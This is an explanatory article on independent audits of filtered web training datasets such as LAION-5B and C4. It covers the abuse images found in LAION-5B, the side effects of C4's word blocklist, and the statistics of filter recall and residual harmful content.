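# Independent audits that found prohibited content in filtered web datasets, including LAION-5B and C4

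## Web datasets, filters and audits

Several large web datasets still contained material that their developers had tried to filter out before release. In the most serious case, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries, among the images indexed by LAION-5B. Developers have used this index of about 5.85 billion images to train image generators. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr recounts that C4, an English text collection that Google made for training language models, still contained pornographic and offensive pages after cleaning.

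Some developers now filter training data so that a language model never learns, for instance, how to make a biological weapon, and then argue that the model lacks this knowledge. These findings bear on that argument because its strength depends on how much the filter misses and whether anyone outside the developer has checked the filtered data.

### From Common Crawl to a training dataset

Most open training datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages run by a small nonprofit of the same name. Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit in 2007, after leaving Google, to give researchers the kind of crawl data that only search companies had. By its own account, Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages, and the archive now exceeds 10 petabytes. At least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions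 of it. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) draws on interviews with the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer. It reports that Common Crawl does not regard the archive as even a representative sample of the web, though people often describe it as "the internet". The archive contains a lot of hate speech and explicit material, and Common Crawl leaves the cleaning to whoever downloads it.

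What people build from the archive takes two forms, and the difference matters for everything an auditor can do later.

Google's engineers introduced C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They described the corpus, which holds the documents themselves, as hundreds of gigabytes of "clean English text". They took the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and dropped lines that did not end in punctuation or had fewer than three words. They also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a language detector did not rate as English with at least 99% probability, and pages containing any word on a list of obscene terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 1.1 billion English documents before these rules were applied and 365 million after. Most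 of the rules remove menus, error messages and fragments and are unrelated to safety, so "clean" here mostly means that the text reads like prose.

To make LAION-5B, an index of image links and captions, the nonprofit LAION searched Common Crawl's metadata for image tags with alt text, the short description a screen reader reads aloud when a user cannot see the picture. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that they then downloaded the images and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and sentences into comparable lists of numbers (embeddings), to remove pairs whose caption did not fit the picture. That cut some 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion. For each remaining pair, LAION published the image's web address, the caption, the dimensions, a score for how well the image and caption matched, and separate scores for watermarks and sexual content. It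 did not publish the images, so anyone who wants to train a model on the index must download them from the original sites.

A saved copy of C4 stays the same, but a copy of LAION-5B is a list of web addresses, many of which stop working over time. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the addresses his team checked were already dead. A model trained before those pages vanished may have learned from images that auditors can no longer examine.

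### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any document containing a listed word. It takes little computation because it only looks up strings, but someone has to know in advance which words mark unwanted documents and rarely appear in acceptable ones. C4's creators used an existing list. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model, used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents already known to concern the subject. With either kind of list, the filter misses pages that cover the same material in other words.

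A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category. It can use context that a word list ignores, but it needs labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep, and a threshold score for removal. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents, some labelled by experts and some by a language model. Classifiers also take more compute than blocklists, so developers often run a blocklist first. In one version of their *Deep Ignorance* pipeline, the classifier reviewed only the documents that the blocklist had flagged, roughly 8 to 9% of the total. A classifier used this way can restore harmless documents that the blocklist flagged, but it can't catch prohibited documents that the blocklist missed. If the blocklist catches 95% of the prohibited documents and the classifier catches 95% of those it receives, the pair catches about 90%.

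Hash matching compares fingerprints of files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is based on how an image looks, so it still matches after resizing and small edits. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simplified method that turns the picture grey, shrinks it, lays a five-by-five grid over it, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The result is a string of 25 digits, and two pictures match when their strings are similar enough. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known real system, also starts by dividing the image into squares.

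Hash matching needs an existing hash list, a child-protection organisation's database of fingerprints of known CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Separating fact from fiction* summarises the check as "is this number in the database". Hash matching misses a newly made image because it is not in the database, even if its content would be obvious to a person. In 2022, Ofcom knew of shared hash lists for CSAM, terrorist content and intimate images published without consent, but none for other harmful material.

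### Illegal, unwanted and hazardous content

Filters have three rather different targets, and a residue that would be tolerable for one may be unacceptable for another.

Illegal content is material that the law forbids people to hold or distribute, most clearly child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Even one such item in a dataset is too many, but the law also restricts who may look for this material, which makes the filter harder to check.

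Unwanted content, such as pornography, insults and spam, is lawful in most places, but developers would rather their models did not learn from it. What counts as unwanted is a policy choice on which developers can reasonably disagree. Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal images from LAION, but they kept offensive ones and tagged them so that users could decide whether to use them. The tags marked about 3% of the images as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work.

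Hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Much of it is legal and useful. A virology paper may help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, and it contains no obscene words and matches no fingerprint. An expert has to decide what counts as hazardous before a filter can look for it, and experts may disagree.

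### How much a filter leaves behind

Three quantities describe a filter's work. Prevalence is the share of items in a dataset that belong to the prohibited category. Recall is the share of prohibited items that the filter catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are prohibited. For a dataset of N items with prevalence p before filtering, and a filter with recall r, the residual content R (the number of prohibited items that remain) is

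R = N × p × (1 − r)

If 1 in 100,000 documents is prohibited, a dataset of one billion documents would contain 10,000 prohibited ones. A filter with 99% recall would miss 100 of them, while one with 95% recall would miss 500, so a difference of only four percentage points leaves five times as many prohibited documents. The number missed also grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. In ten billion similar documents, the filter with 99% recall would miss 1,000.

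Precision largely explains why developers settle for lower recall, although it does not appear in the formula. Suppose the 99% filter also flags one harmless document in every thousand. It then removes 9,900 prohibited documents and about a million harmless ones, for a precision of around 1%. A developer who wants to keep those million documents will raise the threshold, which lowers recall. O'Brien and colleagues instead accepted over-filtering to miss less prohibited content. Their stronger filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.

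Precision is also much easier to measure than recall, since a person can read a sample of what the filter flagged, whereas the documents it missed are unmarked among everything that passed. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026), written for online platforms that use hash matching, therefore says that quality control is likely to need human review of undetected content too. This is hard to do on a web dataset. If 100 prohibited documents remain in a billion, someone reading at random would read about ten million documents for each one found. Developers tend to measure recall on a labeled test set instead, and the result applies to the real dataset only to the extent that the prohibited material there resembles the test set.

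The European Union's disclosure rules for training data do not require developers to publish the recall of their filters. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a general description of the measures a developer took against illegal content, such as keywords and classifiers, but has no field for recall. This part of the template does not cover hazardous knowledge that is legal.

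The formula also shows that a tiny percentage and a serious number can describe the same result. LAION (2024) gives the 1,008 links that Thiel reported as 0.000017% of LAION-5B, which is correct and comes to about one link in 5.8 million. Those links lead to confirmed or likely images of child abuse, and some of the victims appear repeatedly, as Fortune (2023) reported. The percentage is small mainly because the web is large and most of it is harmless, so it reveals almost nothing about the filter. The 1,008 remaining links are consistent with LAION's filter having caught 99% of the abuse images in the crawl or hardly any of them. A percentage is often a sensible measure for unwanted content, since a little spam in a large corpus probably does little harm, but the count matters more for illegal content. Neither figure is much help in judging hazardous knowledge, because the main concern is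 what a model can learn from the documents that remain.

### What makes an audit independent

An independent audit here means an examination of a dataset by people who do not answer to its developer, who choose their own methods and who can publish what they find. Independence comes in degrees. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, sets out a scale that runs from self-review, through a second team under the same management and an outside organisation paid by the developer, to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone else and has enforceable rights of access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that auditors should be able to set their own criteria rather than validate the company's chosen approach.

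The auditors had no enforceable right of access to C4 or LAION-5B, but anyone could obtain the data, which was nearly as good. Thiel told Hendrix that the analysis was possible only because the developers had been open about their training material.

Auditors need more than an available dataset, however. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats those three resources as separate requirements, and the history of C4 supports this. Google released the scripts for making the corpus, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues put a finished copy online. They also published the text as it stood before filtering, which auditors need to work out what share of the prohibited content the filter caught, since the finished dataset shows only what remained.

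The law also makes it harder to audit datasets for CSAM. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. Matches need confirmation because perceptual hashes sometimes pair unrelated pictures.

One confirmed item proves that a dataset contains prohibited content. A search that finds nothing is far weaker evidence that the dataset is clean, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong part of it or used a tool that did not recognise what was there. Thiel's project began with a null result. An outside party had brought the team a sample of suspicious links, and PhotoDNA matched none of them. A broader search of the same dataset later found more than a thousand prohibited images.

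Some rough numbers show how easily this happens. Suppose 100 prohibited documents remain in a billion, and an auditor draws a random 1% of the dataset and checks it with a tool that recognises 80% of prohibited documents. The expected number of finds is 0.8, and the auditor will come away with nothing about 45% of the time. (A clean random sample does put a ceiling on prevalence, but for rare material the ceiling can still allow a great many items.)

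An audit is less likely to find what a filter missed when the auditor and the developer use the same tools. If a developer has removed every match with a given hash list, an auditor who searches with that list will find nothing, even if the dataset contains other prohibited content. Two checks that each miss 10% of prohibited items will together miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same items. In the latter case, the second check may make people more confident in the dataset without catching anything new.

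## What C4's word blocklist removed

C4 is one of the few web datasets for which outsiders can see what a filter removed. Google's engineers published their filtering rules, and Dodge and colleagues later rebuilt the corpus with and without the blocklist of obscene words. The pages that appear only in the version without the blocklist are the ones it removed, and many of them were harmless.

### The cleaning rules

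Google's engineers tested the text for English, punctuation and length. They also deleted every line containing the word "Javascript", because many sites carry a warning to turn it on. As with the blocklist, they removed the whole page if it contained the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or even one curly bracket, since curly brackets are common in code and rare in prose. If the same three consecutive sentences appeared more than once in the data, they kept only one copy. About 750 gigabytes of text remained.

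The blocklist and the curly-bracket rule are equally crude, but the blocklist's mistakes mattered more. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* lists source code among the things unlikely to help with its language model's intended tasks, so losing a programming tutorial to the curly-bracket rule hardly mattered. The blocklist wrongly removed ordinary English prose, which the engineers wanted to keep.

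### A list made for autocomplete

The blocked words came from Shutterstock, a company that licenses stock images. Its engineers wrote *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) to keep embarrassing terms out of the site's search suggestions and recommendations. They describe the contents as subjective and say they chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They also invite readers to add words. The list covers 28 languages, including Klingon. According to Orr, C4's creators used more than 400 words from it.

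The list is sensible for autocomplete, where wrongly blocking "sex" removes one suggestion and the user can still type the word and search for it. In C4, the same match deletes a whole page, which may be a court ruling or a guide to contraception, without anyone noticing.

In July 2022, one of C4's creators explained to Orr why a team at Google had relied on another company's autocomplete list. The creator said that none of the nine engineers on the project was responsible for the dataset, and none felt able to decide for everyone what counts as acceptable web content. Google also would not have let them publish their own exclusion list. Using a public list solved both problems, and the creator called the result "the best bad option". The creator also said that the loss of text by and about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended". This is one person's recollection about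 three years after the event, but it fits the published record, in which the blocklist is one line in a list of cleaning rules.

Shutterstock's list is no longer maintained, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges many such lists into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Removing every page that contains any word on the longer list would presumably delete far more than C4's filter did.

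### Rebuilding C4 with and without the list

Dodge and colleagues produced three versions of the corpus: the April 2019 snapshot with only the language detector applied, a version with every filter except the blocklist, and C4 itself. They counted the pages and tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) in each. Dividing tokens by pages gives the average page length.

| Version | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
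|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,270 |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| C4, with the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed by the blocklist alone | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

The second version was made to allow the subtraction in the last row. It differs from the third version only in the blocklist rule, so any difference between them comes from that rule. An auditor who compared C4 with the raw snapshot would find 735 million pages missing but could not tell which filter had removed each one. The other rules removed 705 million of those pages, and the blocklist removed the rest, about 4% of the total.

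The 30 million also includes only pages that no other rule would have removed. Many pornographic pages are strings of search terms with no full stops, and the punctuation rule presumably deleted many of those by itself. So more than 30 million pages in the snapshot contained a listed word.

The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages that had passed every other filter (30 million of 395 million). Those pages held 21% of the text (42 billion of 198 billion tokens) because they were, on average, about three times as long as the pages that stayed (1,400 tokens versus 430). Language models learn from tokens, so the 21% figure is closer to what the model lost.

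A rule that needs only one match will tend to hit long pages, because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose each word on a page has a probability q of being on the list. The rule then removes a page of n words with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the blocklist, the filter removes about 4% of pages with 430 words, 13% of pages with 1,400 words and 63% of pages with 10,000 words, even though listed words are equally frequent in all of them. In real text, swear words cluster, so a page with one probably has several, and the true figures would rise less steeply with length. Erotic stories may also be longer than other pages. Dodge and colleagues did not break the lengths down by subject, so it's unclear how much of the threefold difference in length comes from arithmetic and how much from the kind of page. Still, the rule removes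 a whole forum thread of two hundred polite posts if one other post contains a listed word. It also keeps short, vicious posts that use no listed words.

The deletions also affected the first model trained on C4, Google's T5. Its engineers built the model's vocabulary largely from the cleaned English text, where the listed words were missing. As a result, T5 has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

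### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the 30 million pages at random. They turned each page into a list of word weights, giving more weight to words that were frequent on that page and rare on others. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. They judged 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the sampled pages, to be largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

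If the sample is representative, around 9 million of the removed pages belonged to largely sexual groups and around 21 million did not. Those 21 million pages, 69% of the total, were not all removed by mistake, because some of the other groups consisted of hate speech, which the engineers also wanted to remove. The groups are also rough. A page of sex education could easily land in a sexual group, and pornographic spam stuffed with medical terms could land in a medical one. Dodge and colleagues add that even human readers would struggle to agree on which pages were inappropriate. Still, the clustering shows that the list removed a great deal of text on subjects nobody had meant to exclude.

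They then used 22 search patterns to find mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated how much more often each kind of mention coincided with removal than it would by chance (pointwise mutual information). Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest link with removal, much stronger than words for race or ethnicity.

That link alone does not prove the removals wrong, since pornographic sites use several of these words as category labels. So the researchers read a random sample of 50 removed pages for "lesbian" and for "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages they read were the kind the list was supposed to catch. The sample is small, so these percentages are imprecise. If they read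 50 pages for each word, as the percentages suggest (11 and 18 pages), the 95% confidence intervals are about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". Even the low ends would mean that the list deleted a substantial amount of ordinary writing about gay people.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found similar side effects in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, which applied the same list to samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot and counted how many mentions of named people it would remove. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. "Sex", "porn" and "nude" were among the five words that matched most often. The study deleted only the sentence containing a listed word, while C4 deletes the whole page, so C4's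 rule would have removed more mentions of all four groups. Part of the difference between men and women reflects the list's purpose, since pornographic actor was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women across this list and the other word lists and classifiers tested.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports an experiment on which web pages survive common cleaning pipelines. C4's list rejected about half of one set of test pages because they discussed sexual selection, the part of evolutionary theory that explains the peacock's tail.

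### Removal by dialect

Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page most resembled, then compared how often the blocklist removed pages in each group. They did not try to identify who had written the pages, which they considered impossible and ethically doubtful. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that the model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English and 7.2% for a remaining "other" category. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were classed as White-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English.

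The reliability of these numbers depends on the dialect model, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built from 59 million tweets sent in 2013 and described in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Each tweet carried a location, which they matched to the racial make-up of the surrounding census area, typically home to between 600 and 3,000 people. The model learned which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It treats a text as a collection of single words, ignoring grammar, and the patterns it learned from tweets may not hold for patents, recipes and news stories.

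The 32% removal rate for Hispanic-aligned English is less reliable than the other high rate because it depends on a category that Blodgett and colleagues, who built the model, left out of their own later analysis. They were unsure what the model had learned about Hispanic-aligned and Asian-aligned language. Spanish words, for instance, had ended up in the Asian category. They therefore used only the African American and white categories.

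*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for African American English on the two versions of C4. The same dialect model classified 447,032 pages as African American English in the version without the blocklist and 280,604 in the version with it, a loss of 37%, which is close to the original 42%. Three native speakers with training in linguistics also read 1,054 of the texts. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the C4 pages to which the model gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

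Another problem is that the dialect model and the blocklist both work on single words, and the same words can trigger both. Blodgett and colleagues found respelled swear words among the terms most typical of Black neighbourhoods on Twitter, and Shutterstock's list includes a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence. A page full of such words is more likely to be classified as African American English and more likely to be deleted, whoever wrote it.

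Song lyrics explain only a little of the drop in African American English pages. Deas and colleagues found substantial overlap with known hip-hop lyrics in nearly 15% of these pages before the blocklist was applied and in 12% afterward. If those shares hold for all the pages the model labelled, the number of pages without such overlap still fell by about 35%. The researchers also used a separate tool to count 17 grammatical constructions, such as "he be driving" for something a person does habitually, and all of them became rarer after the blocklist was applied. This evidence is more convincing because the blocklist contains no grammatical constructions.

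The blocklist removed text resembling African American English at a much higher rate than other text. The 42% removal rate applies to pages that a model trained on 2013 tweets classified as African American English, and more than half of those pages may not be in the dialect.

### What the comparison could not measure

The findings above concern pages that the blocklist wrongly removed. Dodge and colleagues did not count the obscene or hateful pages in C4 that the list missed, although people often cite the study as evidence of both problems. They do write that hateful and lewd content can appear without any of the listed words, and they cite earlier work on innuendo and veiled insults. The evidence that harmful text remains in the corpus comes from other audits.

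Comparing the filtered and unfiltered versions of C4 identifies the pages the blocklist removed, but not the target pages it missed, which remain among the 365 million pages in C4. Calculating recall, the share of target pages that the list caught, requires both counts. The roughly 9 million removed pages in largely sexual groups can stand in for the first count. If 0.1% of the pages left in C4 were also sexual, the list would have caught about 96% of such pages. At 1%, it would have caught about 72%, and at 5%, only about a third. The study does not show which of these figures is closest.

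The published versions make the missing measurement possible. Someone could estimate both kinds of mistake by reading random samples of C4 and of the removed pages. This would take a lot of reading if the pages the blocklist missed were rare, but it would be manageable if they made up 1% of C4, since a sample of 5,000 pages would contain about 50 of them.

Some developers now check how much of the target content a blocklist catches before they use it. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, researchers made a list of terms meant to catch stories and essays about hostile AI. They labelled 529 documents by hand, 230 of them in the target category, and aimed for a list that caught all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. This is an improvement on reusing a list made for a search box. However, because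 the researchers designed the list to catch those 230 documents, catching them all would be weak evidence that it works on documents they had never seen.

### The advice and what developers did with it

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build datasets from the web, mainly because a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it and where, which a list cannot take into account. They also asked developers to document where the text comes from, what it contains, and what the filters excluded. The last request was unusual because it covers text that a description of the finished dataset would leave out, such as the medical pages that were removed.

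Bias remains even when the list is dropped. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer automated filters, which use a trained model to score a text's language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English. In the test by Stranisci and Hardmeier, three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the mentions of people, far fewer than Shutterstock's list, but they too removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men. Anyone can read a blocklist and work out why a page was removed, which is much harder to do with a classifier.

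The one-word rule has become uncommon in recent datasets, at least among developers who describe their filters. FineWeb, a very large English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, reuses some of C4's quality rules, but the description of its filters in *Anti-AI in the Wild* includes no word list. Several projects now check a page's web address for banned words instead of its text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented language models, describes removing pages whose addresses contain banned words, which cut about 1% of the data. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) has three word lists for addresses, and the mildest list requires two matches to reject a page. Such a check usually keeps an article on contraception, because its address is unlikely to contain more than one suspicious word, but it also keeps obscene pages with innocuous addresses.

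Other projects score the text instead. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, includes toxicity filtering among its standard steps. The developers of the Salamandra models used a language model to score pages and removed harmful and adult ones based on those scores.

Shutterstock's list is still in use, with a more lenient rule. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, used its German and English versions to filter web text for a small German and English model, but they remove a page only if more than 0.5% of its words are listed. A page of 1,000 words can therefore contain five listed words and stay, whereas C4's rule would have deleted it for one. They chose a proportion to spare pages with isolated swear words, and it also removes most of the penalty on longer pages. They cite Dodge and colleagues to support blocking web addresses as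 well, which that 2021 study had not tested. Anyone who trains on unmodified C4 is still using text filtered by the original rule.

A word list can also be used to select pages for inspection, in which case a false match takes up a reader's time but removes no text. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb's multilingual successor, searched for every document with more than five words from a profanity list. The search returned 52,354 documents, and all 20 that were checked were pornographic spam.

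The request to document what was excluded has had less success. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers release neither their filtering scripts nor the results. Even publishing the code may not be enough to show what a filter removed. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) states that the filtering software is public but that the developers did not keep the original data. An outsider would therefore have to reassemble the unfiltered text before repeating the comparison made for C4.

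## Harmful text that remained in C4 and similar corpora

Comparing C4 with and without its blocklist shows only which pages the list removed. To find harmful pages that remained in C4 and similar corpora, researchers have run classifiers on a random sample, listed the websites the text came from, and searched the whole corpus for particular words. Each method finds harmful text, but estimating the total amount is much harder.

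### Sampling pages and classifying them

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, randomly sampled 1% of the files in the Common Crawl snapshot of November and December 2020, which holds 2.6 billion pages. Filtering the sample by language left 5,835,339 pages, or about 115 gigabytes of text. This was raw crawl data, so most of their figures describe text before content filtering.

Three methods gave different estimates of the share of pages containing hate speech. HateSonar, a 2017 classifier that relies mainly on word frequencies, flagged 4.02% of the pages. DELIMIT, a 2020 neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%. In the third method, 6.38% of the pages had at least three matches with a list of hateful words and phrases from the database Hatebase.

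The three totals are close, but the tools often flagged different content. The word list picked up racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories, and many of DELIMIT's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list's total also depends heavily on the number of matches required, and would have been 17.78% with one match and 1.16% with ten. Luccioni and Viviano chose three because they knew word lists produce many false alarms. They read samples of the flagged pages but did not report what share really contained hate speech.

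To detect sexually explicit text, they used only a list of terms from adult websites because they found no classifier to compare it with. At least one term appeared on 2.36% of pages, at least three on 1.36%, and at least ten on 0.73%.

Luccioni and Viviano also tested a common filter that scores pages by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model is trained on Wikipedia, so the filter keeps pages that read like Wikipedia, which have low perplexity. They scored every page in the sample and split the pages into three equal groups. Three or more sexual terms appeared on 0.42% of pages in the lowest-perplexity group and 3.11% in the highest. Hate speech rates hardly differed, with DELIMIT flagging 5.77% of pages in the lowest-perplexity group and 5.66% in the highest.

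Because the groups are the same size, these rates also show what would happen if a developer kept only the best third. About 10% of the pages with three or more sexual terms would remain, but so would 37% of the pages that DELIMIT flagged for hate speech. Keeping a third of the pages at random would have left 33%. With HateSonar the figure is 29%, and with the word list 32%, so on all three measures the filter did little or nothing about hate speech beyond making the dataset smaller. (Its designers meant it to select well-written text, and hateful text can be well written.)

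Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model, instead of the older classifiers. They prompted it to judge a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb on five kinds of harm, labeling each page safe, topical or toxic for each kind. A topical page discusses the harm without promoting it, as a news report about a riot does, while a toxic page promotes the harm or takes part in it.

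The five categories are broad. "Ideological harm" includes health misinformation and political radicalisation, "illegal activities" includes guides to fraud and adverts for drug markets, and "self-inflicted harm" includes pages that encourage suicide, extreme dieting or drug abuse.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
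| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic in any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical in any category | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4's rate of toxic content is about half that of Common Crawl. Most of the difference comes from sexual content, which the blocklist caught best. Hate and ideological harm make up a slightly larger share of C4 than of Common Crawl, probably because C4's other rules remove many shopping pages and text fragments, leaving a higher proportion of prose of every kind, including hateful prose. Mendu and colleagues also sorted the pages by subject and found more news, health and law in C4 and FineWeb than in Common Crawl, and less shopping.

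If the sample is representative, 2.1% of C4 is about 7.7 million pages. The 0.5% rate for sexual content means that about 1.8 million sexual pages remained in C4. This allows a rough estimate of the blocklist's recall, which the comparison by Dodge and colleagues could not provide. The blocklist removed about 9 million pages in largely sexual groups, so it caught roughly 83% of the sexual pages that had passed the other rules. The two teams defined sexual content differently and both counts contain errors, so the true figure could easily be quite different. There is no similar estimate for hate speech because nobody has counted the hateful pages that the blocklist removed.

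### What classifier errors do to a measured rate

Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. For toxic pages in general, it had 79% recall and 87% precision. It did best on sexual content (87% recall, 89% precision) and worse on hate and violence (61% recall, 73% precision). In that category, it had trouble with news reports that repeat hateful statements without endorsing them. When harmful content is rare, even a good classifier can produce a measured rate that is several times too high.

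Suppose a share p of the pages is harmful, and the classifier has recall r. It correctly flags p × r of the corpus. Its specificity, s, is the share of harmless pages that it correctly passes, so it wrongly flags another (1 − p) × (1 − s). The measured rate is the sum of the two, and solving for p gives

true prevalence = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If 5,000 of a million pages (0.5%) are harmful, a classifier with 80% recall and 98% specificity will flag 4,000 of them, along with 19,900 (2%) of the 995,000 harmless pages. An auditor who only counts flags will report 23,900 harmful pages, or 2.39%, which is almost five times the true rate, and 83% of the flagged pages will be false alarms. The formula gives the true rate: (0.0239 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0039 / 0.78 = 0.5%.

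The correction only works if the auditor knows the specificity very precisely. In the example, an error of 0.3 percentage points in either direction is enough to make the estimate useless, since the formula gives 0.12% at a specificity of 97.7% and 0.88% at 98.3%. At 97.5% it gives a negative prevalence, so the auditor would at least know that one of the inputs is wrong. Measuring specificity to within 0.3 points would take about 8,400 hand-labelled harmless pages, drawn at random from the corpus.

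The 491 test pages used by Mendu and colleagues have 167 toxic labels. If each label belongs to a different page, the reported precision and recall imply that the prompt wrongly flagged about 20 of the other 324 pages, or 6%. It flagged only 2.1% of all pages in C4, so it must have wrongly flagged less than 6% of the harmless pages there.

The test set explains the mismatch. Mendu and colleagues drew most of it from about 50,000 pages that a deliberately over-inclusive prompt had picked out of a million, and added some unrelated pages for variety. Its harmless pages are therefore unusually easy to mistake for toxic ones, and the prompt being tested should make fewer mistakes on ordinary pages. The true rate in C4 depends on how many fewer, which is unknown. The next table assumes that the 79% recall holds.

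| Specificity on C4 | True toxic rate | Flagged pages that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 99% | 1.4% | 47% |
| 99.5% | 2.0% | 23% |
| 100% | 2.7% | none |

The lower rows seem more plausible to the extent that most web pages are recipes, product descriptions and the like, which a good language model will rarely mistake for toxic text. But that is a guess about the model, and hand-checking a few hundred pages from the flagged part of C4 would have given better evidence.

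A filter has to process billions of pages, so Mendu and colleagues also trained a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on the prompt's labels. It detected 81% of the pages that the prompt had labelled toxic, but only 44% of those in the hate and violence category. These figures measure agreement with the prompt, which missed about a fifth of the toxic pages in the expert-labelled set. A developer who cleaned a corpus with HarmFormer and checked the result with the prompt would probably overestimate how clean it was, because HarmFormer was trained on labels that included the prompt's errors.

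### Listing the source websites

A list of source websites avoids most of these statistical problems. In April 2023 the Washington Post published an analysis of where C4's text came from, and two of its journalists explained their method in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, which had recreated C4, first gave them the 1,000 largest domains. Those held only 8% of the tokens, so the institute extracted all 15.7 million domains. The journalists merged the mobile and language versions of each site and ranked the sites by number of tokens. Similarweb, a web analytics company, supplied categories for about 10 million of them. The rest had no category, often because the site no longer existed.

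The corpus included text from the white supremacist site Stormfront, which ranked 27,505th, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*. It also included text from Kiwi Farms, a site known for harassment campaigns, and the message board 4chan. The Russian state outlet RT and the right-wing site Breitbart were among the 200 largest sources. The journalists write that they spent days going through domain names that contained slurs, obscenities or references to pornography to confirm that the sites existed.

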